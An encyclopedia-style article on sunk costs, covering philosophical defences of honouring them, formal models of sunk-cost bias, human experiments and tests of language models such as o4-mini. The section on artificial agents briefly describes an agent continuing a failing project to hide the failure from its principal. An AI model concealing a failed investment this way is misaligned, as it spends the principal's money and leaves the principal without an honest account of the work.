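Other people can also rely on someone's reluctance to waste money to predict what they will do. The Prindle Institute (2022) gives the example of a friend who doubts you will come to a concert. If the friend knows you tend to honour sunk costs, showing them your ticket gives them good reason to believe you. McAfee and colleagues also list reputation as a consideration. For instance, a contractor known for finishing jobs may get better terms from customers.

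Stopping can cost an agent later business if others blame it for abandoning the project. In the project whose prize has fallen to 25, continuing yields 5 and stopping yields 8. If stopping would also lose the agent 5 in later business, it is worth only 3, and the agent should continue. An economist can accept this argument and still hold that sunk costs are irrelevant, because the only change is to drop the assumption that nobody will respond to the decision. The loss depends on what others expect and see, so an agent that took over the project for nothing but would get the same blame for abandoning it should also continue.

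Doody has a more ambitious argument about reputation. He starts by asking why people feel pressure to honour some sunk costs but not others. For example, nobody who has paid for fire insurance and never had a fire feels they should burn their house down to get some use out of the premiums.

Losing money is not enough to create pressure to honour a sunk cost. In one of Doody's cases, someone goes to an opera house just to change a $1,000 bill. The clerk mistakenly hands back nine $100 bills and an opera ticket that looks like a tenth. The person has lost $100 and gained a non-refundable ticket, as if they had bought it, but they feel no need to go. Doody thinks the difference is that buying a ticket reveals something about what the buyer wanted or expected.

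Doody says that a person has suffered "diachronic misfortune" when their series of choices leads to an outcome they consider worse than one that different choices would have produced. Bad luck alone can cause this. Someone who buys a $100 ticket and then stays at home has clearly suffered it, since they could have stayed at home and kept the money. Either they changed their mind or they lost a bet about how they would feel. If they go, other people can believe that they wanted to go all along. In Doody's view, people feel pressure to continue when stopping would reveal a misfortune and continuing would help hide it.

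| Case | Would stopping expose a misfortune? | Would carrying on hide it? | Pressure to carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opera ticket bought on purpose | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opera ticket received as change | No, the person never chose to buy it | Nothing to hide | No |
| Raincoat rented for a camping trip that stays dry | Yes | No, everyone can see the sky | No |
| Fire insurance on a house that does not burn | Yes | No, nobody would believe the owner wanted a fire | No |

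The raincoat example is also his, and it shows why misfortune alone cannot explain the pressure. Like the opera-goer, the camper has lost a bet, but wearing the coat in sunshine only draws attention to the loss. The explanation in the last row extends his account to the insurance case.

Doody then argues that it is reasonable to want to hide such misfortunes. People need partners who are predictable and successful, and they usually have little information to judge by. Someone who visibly changes their mind or loses bets looks like a poor partner, even if each decision was sensible. He suggests that social evolution has therefore given people a desire to tell a flattering story about themselves for its own sake. He compares it to a taste for sweetness, which evolved because sugar contains calories but makes people enjoy artificial sweeteners too. The desire can therefore affect what people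 do even in private, when no reputation is at stake.

He rejects the premise that the opera-goer faces the same outcomes with a bought ticket as with a found one. Staying at home exposes a misfortune only if the ticket was bought. If people care about exposing a misfortune, that exposure belongs in F(a), and the price of the ticket can still cancel out.

One objection is that someone who goes to the opera to protect their image is not really honouring a sunk cost, any more than someone whose ticket would explode if they stayed at home. Doody answers that, in the cases where people feel the pressure, staying at home is embarrassing because they have paid, whereas buying a ticket does not normally involve an explosive. If "honouring sunk costs" excludes even the motive of protecting one's image, he doubts that anybody ever does it, in which case it could hardly be called a fallacy. He accepts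 that someone who mainly wants to make money should ignore sunk costs.

Doody's evolutionary account explains why people might want to tell a flattering story about themselves better than it shows that they should act on that desire. A taste for sugar is also understandable, but it is a bad guide to diet where sugar is cheap. Doody claims only that the desire can justify going out when nothing more important outweighs it. This leaves open how often a flattering story is worth a dull evening or another year of a failing project.

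### Options that the agent cannot rank

The standard argument against honouring sunk costs assumes that an agent can compare its options once it ignores the sunk cost. Economists call preferences complete when, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Sher, Müller-Trede and McKenzie, in *Choices without preferences* (2025), reject completeness as a requirement of rationality and doubt that people's preferences are complete. They propose dividing the theory of rational choice into one part about what an agent prefers and another, "implementation theory", about how it should act when its preferences leave a choice open.

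For example, someone may be unable to rank a job in Oslo against one in Lisbon without being indifferent between them. If they were indifferent, an extra €1,000 a year would make them prefer Oslo, but it may well not. Suppose this person has the Oslo job with the extra €1,000, swaps it for the Lisbon job, and later swaps that for the Oslo job without the extra. Neither swap went against their preferences, but they have ended up €1,000 a year worse off.

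An agent can prevent this by following a rule of keeping what it has. Mandler (2025), in *The Rationality of Choice*, argues that agents with incomplete preferences can protect themselves from harm by staying with the status quo unless an alternative is clearly better. Sher and colleagues use conservative policies of this kind to explain several supposed anomalies, including the sunk cost effect. IESE, the business school where Müller-Trede teaches, describes the benefit as consistency and stability after an uncertain choice.

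The cancellation argument still holds, because subtracting the same cost from two options that an agent cannot rank leaves it unable to rank them. The conservative rule then applies equally to the person who got the Oslo job by luck and the one who spent €5,000 on moving there. It therefore justifies staying put, but not greater loyalty to whatever cost more. The rule does not apply when an agent can rank its options. If continuing earns 5 and stopping earns 8, and money is all that matters, the agent should stop.

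### Redeeming past sacrifices

The philosopher Thomas Kelly gave the best-known argument that the past can be a reason in itself. In his 2004 paper, which Marginal Revolution quotes in *When is it rational to honor sunk costs?* (2004), he observes that one might prefer that other people's sacrifices for some valuable end "not be in vain". Doody quotes a more exact version, in which one wants the sacrifices to help bring about the end for which people made them.

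Suppose soldiers have died taking a bridge in order to free a town. Their army can now free the town by advancing from the bridge or by another road, equally fast and at equal risk. Someone with Kelly's preference would choose the bridge, so that the deaths helped to free the town. Kelly also considers an agent that already knows how every option will turn out. This agent can learn nothing about the future from past sacrifices, yet Kelly thinks those sacrifices could still matter to its choice.

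He rejects the premise that everything that matters about the past is already settled. Kauppinen defends a similar view with an observation from the philosopher Arthur Danto. In 1618, even someone who knew every event of that year could not have known that the Thirty Years War had begun. Later events made it true that the war began that year, without causing anything to happen in 1618. In the same way, later success may turn an otherwise wasted effort into a contribution.

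In one of Kauppinen's cases, Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction, has job offers from two charities. One helps immigrants and the other helps young people, many of whom have problems with drugs and alcohol. He would do equally well and do the same amount of good in either job. Kauppinen supposes that both offers come with a pill that would make Jerry forget his addiction, so that his future feelings cannot affect which job is better. Kauppinen still thinks Jerry has a reason to take the job helping young people, because it would make something of his worst years.

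The formula shows exactly where this departs from the standard view. Let k be the share of a past cost that finishing redeems:

V(finish) = F(finish) − (1 − k)c

V(stop) = F(stop) − c

The past cost cancels as usual if k is 0, and counts only against stopping if k is 1, as in the sunk cost fallacy. The dispute is therefore about whether finishing redeems any of the past cost. With a prize of 25, a past payment of 10 and a k of 0.4, finishing comes to 5 − 6 = −1 and stopping to 8 − 10 = −2, so the agent continues, whereas it would stop under the standard view.

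Kauppinen agrees with economists that having spent $120 on a concert ticket is no reason to use it if someone gives you a ticket to a band you would much rather see that night. The money is gone whichever concert you attend, and going to the worse one does not make the purchase a better one. But he would call a cost sunk only if nothing the agent can do will noticeably change its value. Redeemable efforts are then not fully sunk, so he can keep the rule against honouring sunk costs and still allow people to act for the sake of the past. On the usual definition, by contrast, Jerry's lost years are sunk because he cannot get them back.

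A critic may treat redemption as part of the outcome, as Hammond's conditions allow, and include it in F(a). But doing so gives up the practical rule, because the agent must then know what people sacrificed before it can value its options.

Bass finds the same difficulty in promises. Suppose you make a promise to a dying person, and nobody else knows of it. Breaking it cannot hurt your reputation, yet most people would take it especially seriously. A defender of the standard view can say that you value being someone who keeps promises, and would lose that by breaking one. But then a person on the way to an unwanted weekend at a resort can say that they value being someone who honours sunk costs. Bass concludes that the standard theory is incomplete, since it cannot approve of the promise-keeper without also approving of the resort-goer. He might have distinguished them on the ground that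 breaking a promise wrongs somebody, while leaving a hotel room unused does not. In that respect, finishing what others died for looks more like keeping a promise than like taking a trip to avoid wasting the deposit.

His own suggestion concerns works whose parts gain value from fitting together, such as a half-written symphony. Finishing it would give the earlier movements a place in a whole. This reason is partly forward-looking, because a composer who found the unfinished score in an attic might also want to complete it. Only the wish that one's own months of work amount to something depends on having done the work. Nozick has such wishes in mind when he says long projects help define our sense of ourselves and our lives.

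The most serious practical worry is escalation. Suppose the agent with a k of 0.4 makes its second payment, and the prize then falls to 8. Finishing is worth −2 − 12 = −14 and stopping is worth 4 − 20 = −16, so the agent spends another 10 to win 8. Each payment increases the amount that finishing would redeem, and where the sunk costs are lives, each new death adds a reason to risk more. A defender of redemption can reply that a failed attempt redeems nothing and adds new losses, so the agent should multiply the benefit by the chance of success. That helps when success is unlikely, but in this example success is certain and the agent still pays more than the prize is worth.

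### Which arguments apply to artificial agents

These arguments concern people, so extending them to machines requires inference. The argument from evidence transfers most easily. An artificial agent may take over a half-finished task from another agent, or return to one after losing its record of earlier reasoning, and find little except a record of what has been spent. It can then reasonably infer that somebody once thought the task worth the money. But a designer can do better by storing the original forecast and the reasons for it, so that the agent doesn't have to reconstruct them from the spending.

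Nozick's argument is much weaker for an agent that can commit itself by other means. A designer who wants it to resist temptation can remove or penalise the tempting option, or program the agent to keep to its plan. These commitments can include exceptions, so that the agent keeps to a plan when its valuation has merely drifted but drops it when the customer cancels. A tendency to honour sunk costs would push it to continue in both cases. An agent whose preferences never reverse as a reward approaches does not have the concertgoer's problem.

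Reputational arguments can apply even to an agent with no reputation of its own, because it may act for a principal (a person or organisation) that has one. If a company's purchasing agent abandons a half-completed deal, the supplier will blame the company. The agent should then count the expected damage to the company's reputation as a reason not to stop, though the company can probably estimate that damage better. Copies of one program may also share a reputation, since a customer who sees one copy abandon a job will expect the same of the others.

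Doody's argument looks weaker when an agent works for somebody else. The principal needs to hear about a failed investment early, while there is still money to save, and an agent that continues in order to hide the failure is spending the principal's money on its own image. An artificial agent should also have less need to hide failures. Doody traces this need to observers who cannot see how someone reached a decision and so judge it by the result, but an artificial agent can keep a record of what it knew and expected at the time. However, Doody cites evidence that people judge decisions by their outcomes even when they have this information.

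Incomplete preferences may be common in artificial agents, because a designer can easily give an agent several goals without saying how to trade them off. Staying with the current project unless another is clearly better would keep such an agent from making a series of switches that leaves it worse off. It may also save deliberation. To follow this rule, the agent needs to know which project is under way, but not how much it has spent.

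Whether an artificial agent could have a past worth redeeming for its own sake depends on what, if anything, is good for it. Kauppinen ties the value of redemption to excellence in pursuing long-term aims, and to attitudes such as self-respect and pride. A principal may well have such attitudes, or may care about sacrifices that other people made. The agent then has a reason to give the past some weight on the principal's behalf, but it should ask the principal how much. A principal who only wants a return on the money would set k at zero.

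## Formal models of an agent that counts sunk costs

In a single choice, a weight on past spending, such as the k in the redemption formula, only affects whether the agent finishes or stops. Over a whole project, it also makes the agent's spending today affect how willing it will be to stop tomorrow. Computer scientists have studied this by comparing the results of an agent that has such a weight with those of an agent that ignores the past. They call the weight a sunk-cost bias, and they concentrate on cases where there is no good reason to honour sunk costs.

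### A penalty for quitting

Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias*, represent a project as a graph of nodes joined by arrows. The agent starts at one node and tries to reach a target that gives a reward R. At each node it can either quit or incur the node's cost and move along a randomly selected arrow. No route leads back to an earlier node. This is a Markov decision process, so an unbiased agent can solve it with the Bellman equation, working backwards from the target and assigning quitting a value of 0.

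A biased agent that has spent K so far treats quitting as if it cost λK, so it continues when its expected payoff from going on is at least −λK. The penalty affects only the decision. The agent's performance is measured by its actual reward and costs.

In the three-payment project, an agent that has made one payment and sees the prize fall to 25 can get 5 by continuing or 8 by stopping. The penalty reduces the apparent value of stopping to 8 − 10λ, so the agent wrongly continues when λ exceeds 0.3. The arithmetic is the same for redemption, with k in place of λ, so the two agents behave identically here. They differ only in whether the extra amount stands for something of value.

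Instead of penalizing quitting, one can add λK to the reward, as *Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) does in an earlier model without chance. After one payment, the agent then acts as if the prize were 25 + 10λ. An unbiased agent would need a prize above 28 to continue at that point, so the biased agent continues if λ is above 0.3. After two payments, the biased agent adds 20λ to the prize. With λ at 0.3, it would then finish for any prize above 8, while an unbiased agent would need a prize above 14.

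Both versions treat all spending alike, which doesn't fit some ordinary cases well. In *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization*, Eyster, Li and Ridout (2021) describe Bob, who has paid $100 for a basketball ticket. On the day of the game there is a snowstorm, and going would leave him $20 worse off than staying at home. The λ model predicts that he goes if his λ is above 0.2. If Bob had instead paid the $100 for a financial option, and exercising it would lose him another $20, the model predicts that he would exercise it with the same λ, though hardly anyone would. The paper's rival theory is that people adopt preferences that justify their earlier choices. Bob goes to the game because he can persuade himself that he loves basketball, but he lets the option expire because he can't persuade himself that he likes losing money. λ therefore describes someone's attachment to a project better than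 their attitude to money in general.

### Agents that do and do not foresee their bias

A naive agent doesn't know about its bias, so it plans as if it will ignore sunk costs from the next step onwards. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts what it will do at every later node, but it can't remove the bias.

Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the difference with a slot machine that pays $10 with probability 1/3. The first round costs $3 as a promotion, and the second costs $4. The first round is worth 10/3 − 3 = 1/3 on average and the second 10/3 − 4 = −2/3, so an unbiased agent plays once. An agent with λ = 1/3 that loses the first round plays again, because quitting carries a penalty of 1, which is worse than an expected loss of 2/3. A naive agent doesn't anticipate this, so it starts playing and has an expected payoff of 1/3 − 2/3 × 2/3 = −1/9. A sophisticated agent anticipates the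 second round and never starts, so it gets 0 and misses the first round's expected gain of 1/3.

The same thing can happen in the three-payment project. Suppose the prize is equally likely to be 58 or 25, and the agent finds out which after the first payment. An unbiased agent starts, then finishes if the prize is 58 and switches to the side job if it is 25. This earns an average of −10 + ½ × 38 + ½ × 8 = 13, compared with 12 from doing the side job throughout. An agent with λ = 0.4 would finish either way, for an average of 11.5. It starts anyway if it is naive, but takes the side job if it is sophisticated.

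The penalty and the growing reward are also not interchangeable when an agent that continues might fail to finish. If the slot-machine player added the $1 to the prize, it would quit, because a third of $11 is less than the $4 price. It would get the bonus only if it won, whereas playing on postpones the penalty whether or not it wins.

### How much the bias can cost

A naive agent's expected loss can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this by constructing an example. Suppose the reward is 100 and the penalty for quitting is half of what the agent has spent (λ = 0.5). The agent starts with two attempts that cost 50 each and succeed half the time, so each breaks even on average. A quarter of the time both fail, and the agent has spent 100. The reward is then out of reach, and the remaining steps cost 50, 75, 112.5 and so on, always half of what the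 agent has already spent. Each step therefore costs the same as quitting, but the agent believes that if it takes one more step, it can quit afterwards with no penalty. The proof assumes that it continues when indifferent. After ten of these steps, it has spent about 5,767.

The loss grows exponentially only if prices rise with the agent's spending. If every step cost the same, the loss would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. The authors still see the low starting price as a practical warning, and compare it to an investing app that gives new customers a free share.

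A sophisticated agent never starts a project on which it expects to lose. It errs by being too cautious, and its expected payoff is at most λR/(1 + λ) below the unbiased agent's. The proof uses a hypothetical agent that copies the unbiased agent until that agent would quit, and then copies the sophisticated one.

1. The sophisticated agent does at least as well as the hybrid. They differ only where the sophisticated agent quits first, and it quits only when it correctly expects to lose by going on.
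2. Suppose the hybrid has spent K when the unbiased agent would quit. It goes on only if its expected further loss is at most λK. Overall, then, it falls short of the unbiased agent by at most λW, where W is the unbiased agent's average spending on failed attempts, counting successful ones as zero.
3. The unbiased agent's payoff is at most R − W. If that payoff is above λR/(1 + λ), W must be below R/(1 + λ), and λW is below λR/(1 + λ). If the payoff is lower, the sophisticated agent can't fall further behind than the whole of it, because it can always get 0 by not starting.

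The loss has tighter limits for some kinds of graph. In a fan, each stage either succeeds or leads to the next stage, as in a development project where every new prototype might work. The loss in a fan is at most λR/e, where e is about 2.718. Only one route through a fan ends in failure, and an unbiased agent follows it only while the chances of success justify the costs, which limits how much it can waste.

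| Largest possible loss of a sophisticated agent, as a share of R | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any graph | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Limit for fans | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| Exact worst case with three nodes | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The worst case for larger graphs is an open question, though the paper conjectures that fans are the worst graphs when λ is at most 1. It also describes a series of fans in which the loss approaches λR/e, but λ shrinks towards zero as the fans grow, so the series doesn't show how much an agent with λ fixed at 0.5 could lose.

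### Sunk costs and present bias together

When outcomes are certain, sunk-cost bias alone does no harm, because the agent picks the best route at the start and has no reason to leave it. Outcomes are certain in the 2017 model too, but its agents also have present bias, the tendency to give immediate costs too much weight. An agent multiplies the cost of its next step by a number b, which is at least 1, and leaves later costs unchanged. A step that looked acceptable in advance can therefore look too costly when the agent reaches it.

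Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a yoga class with a long-term benefit of 19. A basic gym membership costs 1, and attending the class costs 12 in fees and effort. A deluxe membership costs 4, and attending costs 10. The basic membership is better, with a payoff of 6 against 5. Let b = 2 and λ = ½. A naive agent buys the basic membership, but on the day of the class the 12 feels like 24. Going would feel like a loss of 5 and staying away like a loss of only ½, so the agent stays away and wastes the 1 it spent on the membership.

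A sophisticated agent buys the deluxe membership. On the day, going feels like 19 − 20 = −1 and wasting the membership feels like −2, so the agent goes. This is Nozick's argument for buying concert tickets early. The agent ends up 1 worse off than under the ideal plan, but a sophisticated agent with present bias alone would buy no membership and get nothing.

In another example, sunk cost bias has the opposite effect. A student has four weeks to complete three assignments for a reward of 17.5. Doing one assignment in a week costs 4, and doing two costs 10. With b = 2, a student who has only present bias and knows it does one assignment in each of the last three weeks. The student keeps to this schedule because leaving two assignments for the final week would mean dropping the course. With λ = ¾ as well, the student would do two in the final week to avoid wasting the work on the first, and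 so would put them off. Foreseeing this, the student weighs the first assignment at 8 and the other two at 10, which together exceed the reward, and never enrols.

| Agent | Payoff from the gym | Payoff from the course |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 6 | 5.5 |
| Present bias only, sophisticated | 0 | 5.5 |
| Both biases, sophisticated about both | 5 | 0 |

A reluctance to waste past effort therefore helps when the threat of quitting prevents a good plan, as in the gym example, but not when the plan depends on that threat, as in the course example.

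An agent that is sophisticated about both biases gets a payoff at most (b − 1)C lower than the unbiased agent's, where C is the cost of the cheapest route to the target. If the reward is at least bC, the sophisticated agent always reaches the target and incurs a cost of at most bC, because sunk-cost bias can only raise the perceived reward along the way. If the reward is smaller, the unbiased agent's payoff is less than (b − 1)C, and the sophisticated agent can always get 0 by not starting, as the student does. The bound does not hold for agents that are sophisticated about only one of the biases. An agent that foresees its present bias but overlooks its sunk-cost bias keeps changing its plan as the perceived reward grows, and its costs can rise exponentially with the number of changes.

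*Sunk Cost as a Self-Management Device* reaches a similar conclusion without a fixed penalty. In its model, someone with severe present bias may take a costly action to signal to their future self that the project is likely to succeed. The future self treats the spending as evidence.

### Why sophisticated planning is hard

An unbiased agent needs only one value for each node, because its route there makes no difference. A sophisticated agent with sunk-cost bias also has to work out what it would do at each node for every amount it might already have spent. A project with 40 stages, each of which could cost either of two amounts, has about a trillion possible routes, and they may all lead to different totals.

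The 2021 paper proves that finding this agent's best policy is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. The proof starts from the knapsack problem of counting how many selections from a set of objects stay within a weight limit. In the corresponding graph, a coin toss for each object decides whether the agent incurs a cost equal to the object's weight. At a later node, the agent continues at a loss only if it has already spent more than the limit. Its expected payoff at the start therefore depends on the share of selections that fit. Varying the costs and observing when the agent is willing to start would reveal the exact number.

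The 2017 paper proves that, in its model, it is NP-hard to tell whether a sophisticated agent will find any route to the target. The proof uses a graph whose last step is so expensive that the agent will take it only after spending a certain amount, but the agent won't begin a route that costs more than that amount. The agent can therefore reach the target only if some of a given set of numbers add up to exactly the right total, and finding such numbers is a well-known hard problem.

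These proofs show that a fast planning method would also solve other hard problems fast, and they need no unproved assumption. Concluding that no fast method exists does need one, P ≠ NP, which says that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm also counts solutions. But its running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so this does not refute P ≠ NP, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* also points out. Neither paper on sunk costs relied on the refuted hypothesis, but anyone who had used it to argue that this kind of planning must take exponential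 time would need a new argument. The new algorithms don't offer a practical shortcut, since neither company means its algorithm to be run, as *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) notes.

Many realistic cases are still easy to solve. If all costs are whole numbers, the agent can fill in a table with a row for each node and a column for each possible total. With 50 nodes and costs that add up to 1,000, the table has about 50,000 entries. Kleinberg and colleagues give a method of this kind for the 2017 model, and adding the running total to the state also works when chance is involved. The problem is seriously difficult only when the number of possible totals is enormous.

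### Selling before a deadline

Kawase and Nakayoshi (2026), in *Sequential Selling with Sunk Cost Bias*, study a problem in which an owner has T days to sell a car. The owner receives one offer each day from a known distribution, pays c to wait another day, and must accept the last day's offer if the car is still unsold. By day t the owner has spent c(t − 1), so the sunk cost depends only on the date.

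Selling on day t feels worse by λc(t − 1), because the seller wants to recover what the waiting has cost. The paper distinguishes three types of seller by what they expect to happen to this penalty if they wait. The "optimistic" seller corresponds to the naive agent of the 2021 model, and the paper gives "naive" a new meaning.

| Seller | Expected penalty after waiting | Behaviour | Largest loss compared with an unbiased seller |
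|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | None | Holds out for too much | λc(T − 1)(T − 2)/2 |
| Naive | The same as today | Sells at the right time | 0 |
| Sophisticated | Larger by λc for each day | Sells too early | λc(T − 1) |

On day t, an optimistic seller may reject an offer that is better than waiting by as much as λc(t − 1). A seller who wrongly waits one day can do so again the next, so the losses through day T − 1 can total as much as λc(T − 1)(T − 2)/2. This total grows with the square of T, not exponentially, because the daily cost is fixed. According to the paper, exponential losses return if the daily cost can vary.

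The naive seller subtracts today's penalty from the value of selling now and from the value of selling on any later day. Because every course of action ends in a sale, the penalty is the same for every option and cancels, as an ordinary sunk cost does. In the slot machine, a win would avoid the penalty, so the penalty would not cancel.

For the sophisticated seller, each day of waiting costs c in money and adds λc to the penalty, so it behaves exactly like an unbiased seller whose daily cost is (1 + λ)c. It overstates the cost of waiting by λc a day, and because it can wait at most T − 1 days, its loss can't exceed λc(T − 1). The loss comes close to this limit when the price rises by slightly less than (1 + λ)c a day. With c = 1, λ = 1 and 11 days, an unbiased seller would wait for a price of nearly 20 and net almost 10 after waiting costs, while the sophisticated seller would accept 0 on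 the first day.

Typical losses can be much smaller. The paper's worked example has 12 days, c = 1, λ = 1 and offers spread evenly between 0 and 8. The unbiased and naive sellers accept anything above about 4 for most of the period and make 5.00 on average. The sophisticated seller accepts anything above about 2.3 and makes 4.76. The optimistic seller's minimum starts at 4 and rises by about 1 a day, so from day 6 it is higher than any possible offer. About a fifth of the time, this seller still has the car on the last day, having spent 11 to get an average price of 4. Its average profit is 3.12. Raising the daily cost to 4 would increase that profit to 4, because the optimistic seller would then accept the first offer.

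The sophisticated agents of 2021 and 2026 also differ in what they count as a cost. In the slot machine, the sophisticated agent counts only actual money when it plans, and uses its later bias to predict what it will do. The sophisticated seller also counts the later penalties as costs to avoid. Eyster and colleagues draw the same distinction in their theory, where they call the second kind of agent an "empathetic sophisticate". A person may suffer from regret, so it can make sense to sell early and avoid some of it. If the penalty in a program is only a flaw in how it chooses, planning around the flaw is useful, but giving up money to avoid the penalty gains the program's owner nothing.

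## How people and language-model agents treat sunk costs

A penalty for quitting matters in practice only if real agents behave as though they had one. Psychologists have looked for such behaviour in people since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have given similar tests to language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of human writing and can act as agents when given tools such as a search engine. Their training text includes many people who keep spending on failing projects because of what they have already spent, and many textbooks that warn against doing so, so it is hard to guess whether a model will imitate the people or follow the textbooks.

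Doody's test requires changing only the past spending. Most of the experiments change something else too, or don't change the spending at all.

### Experiments with people

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play a financial executive. Some chose which of two company divisions would receive $10 million for research. They then learned how that division had done over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. Other students made only the second decision, after a predecessor had made the first. Students gave the most money to the previously chosen division when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Staw called this escalation of commitment, which means putting more resources into a failing course of action.

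The company had spent the same $10 million in either case, so the experiment varied students' responsibility for the choice, not the sunk cost. It probably also varied their beliefs about the division. A student who picked a division had presumably seen something promising in it, while one who inherited the choice may have disagreed with it from the start.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) reran the condition in which participants were personally responsible for a decision that had bad results, and observed no escalation. Some participants cut the failing division's funds and others split the money about evenly. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one failure from 2021 and one mixed result from 2022. *A Replication and Extension of Three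 Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support.

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) sold season tickets for a university theatre to the first 60 people who asked, charging them $15, $13 or $8 at random and explaining the discounts as a promotion. Excluding six people who were buying as couples, those who had paid the full $15 used an average of 4.11 tickets over the first five plays, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 in the two discount groups. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

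This comes close to Doody's test, because everyone held the same tickets and chance had decided the price. The only other difference was that some buyers had up to $7 more to spend elsewhere. But the evidence is thin, because both comparisons only narrowly passed a one-tailed significance test and a $2 discount had as much effect as a $7 discount. An agent that weighted past spending by a fixed λ would have responded more to the larger discount.

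Arkes and Blumer found a far bigger effect with a questionnaire. In one version, an airline has put $10 million into developing a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling one that is faster and far more economical. Of 48 students, 41 said the airline should spend the last 10% of the money. In the other version, the airline has spent nothing, and an employee suggests using the last $1 million of the research budget to develop such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students said yes.

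However, the first airline gets a $10 million plane for another $1 million, while the second gets only what $1 million can build. Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and raised the second airline's cost to $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But that airline still has the whole $10 million to spend, while the first has only $1 million left. Doody's test requires a third version, in which an airline that has spent nothing can finish somebody else's 90% complete plane for $1 million.

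Another of Arkes and Blumer's questions shows how much such a comparison can change the conclusion. A student has bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, then notices that they fall on the same weekend. The student expects to enjoy Wisconsin more. Asked which trip to take, 33 of 61 students (54%) chose Michigan, apparently because it had cost more. But when Arkes and Blumer later asked a different group to imagine winning a free choice between the same two trips, 44 of 86 (51%) still chose Michigan. Perhaps many students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite being told they would enjoy Wisconsin more. Economics students answered the original question much like everyone else, but this is weak evidence about how they treat sunk costs, because having paid made so little difference to the answers.

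Their question about TV dinners avoids this problem. Someone has bought two identical dinners, one for $3 on sale and one for $5, and can eat only one. Of 89 students, 66 had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner. The dinners differ only in their past price, which broke the tie for about a quarter of the students. This result does not show that anyone would eat a worse dinner because it had cost more.

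Arkes and Blumer think people honor sunk costs mainly to avoid looking wasteful. They asked students to imagine a printer who has just spent $200,000 and can now buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. When the $200,000 had gone on delivery trucks, 49 of 64 students said they would buy the press. When it had gone on another new press, 43 of 81 did. The printer has spent the same amount in both cases, but the bargain makes the earlier purchase look pointless only in the second. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* reports a replication of three later studies by Arkes on the same theme, with 659 participants. Two of the three effects appeared again, but both were smaller. In a scenario about a tent project, for example, the effect size fell from 0.23 to 0.09.

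Across the wider literature, people tend to invest more in a failing project when they have already invested more in it. Other animals seem to behave similarly. The reference entry *sunk cost fallacy* cites a 2018 study by Sweis and colleagues, in which mice, rats and humans were all sensitive to sunk costs once they had decided to pursue a reward. Doody's account of why people honour sunk costs is unlikely to explain all such behaviour, because it relies on a concern to protect one's reputation for good judgement, which mice don't have.

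### A language model as a business executive

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted Staw's task for o4-mini, an OpenAI model from April 2025. They ran 6,500 trials in four studies. The first study, with 2,000 trials, followed Staw's original most closely. The table gives the average amount, out of $20 million, that the model put into the division that had received the first investment.

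| Who made the first investment | After poor results | After good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

The model moved most of the money to the other division after poor results. It gave a failing division slightly less when it had made the first choice itself, the opposite of Staw's finding. But in that condition, Barkett and colleagues also told the model that senior managers were watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgement. This warning about the future could explain the difference of about half a million dollars, even if the model treated the past the same way in every condition.

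In the second study, also with 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice-president who had made the first investment alone. In the 500 trials where the division had done badly and the vice-president wanted to reinvest in it, the model never agreed. The overall "escalation support" rate of 26% is harder to interpret because it also counts trials in which the vice-president proposed moving the money elsewhere.

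The third study had two models exchange three rounds of messages about a failing investment before deciding. Barkett and colleagues recorded escalation in 249 of 251 trials (99.2%) when the prompt described the models as peers, and in 115 of 249 (46.2%) when it described one as a vice-president with the final say and the other as an assistant.

The study by Barkett and colleagues doesn't establish how often pairs of agents escalate. They do not define what counted as escalation, and they give no rate for a single model on the same measure, so the effect of adding a peer is unknown. Some of their figures also contradict each other. They report that the Consumer Products division received an average of 46.2% of the money under hierarchy and 99.2% among peers, the same figures as the escalation rates. They put the average over all 500 trials at 48.7%, but two groups of nearly equal size with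 those averages would give about 73%. The study is still a good reason to test pairs of agents again, because people who build teams of agents have a serious problem if agents that talk to each other really escalate almost every time.

The fourth study put the model under heavy pressure by having it play, in 2,000 trials, a finance executive who had championed Division A for more than twenty years. Division A was declining while its competitor gained momentum. The executive held stock options tied to Division A, feared for their job and reputation, was going through a divorce and had a child's college fees to pay. In each trial, the model divided $50 million between the two divisions. It gave Division A 68.95% on average, and at least 60% in nearly all the trials.

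Much of this pressure concerns the future. If the options will gain value when Division A recovers, the executive has a reason to support it however much the company has already spent. Someone hired yesterday with the same options would have the same reason. An agent that puts its own pay before its employer's interests has a conflict of interest, which is a different problem from honouring a sunk cost.

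Barkett and colleagues could have separated the two by comparing this executive with a newcomer who had the same options, or with a veteran who had none. They had no comparison group and instead measured the result against an even split. They also asked the model to decide as a leader confronting sunk costs, which may have suggested how it should respond.

### No effect in gpt-oss-120B

In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) asked gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, whether to continue a project with poor prospects. Some versions of the scenario included a sentence about money already invested, and the versions were otherwise the same.

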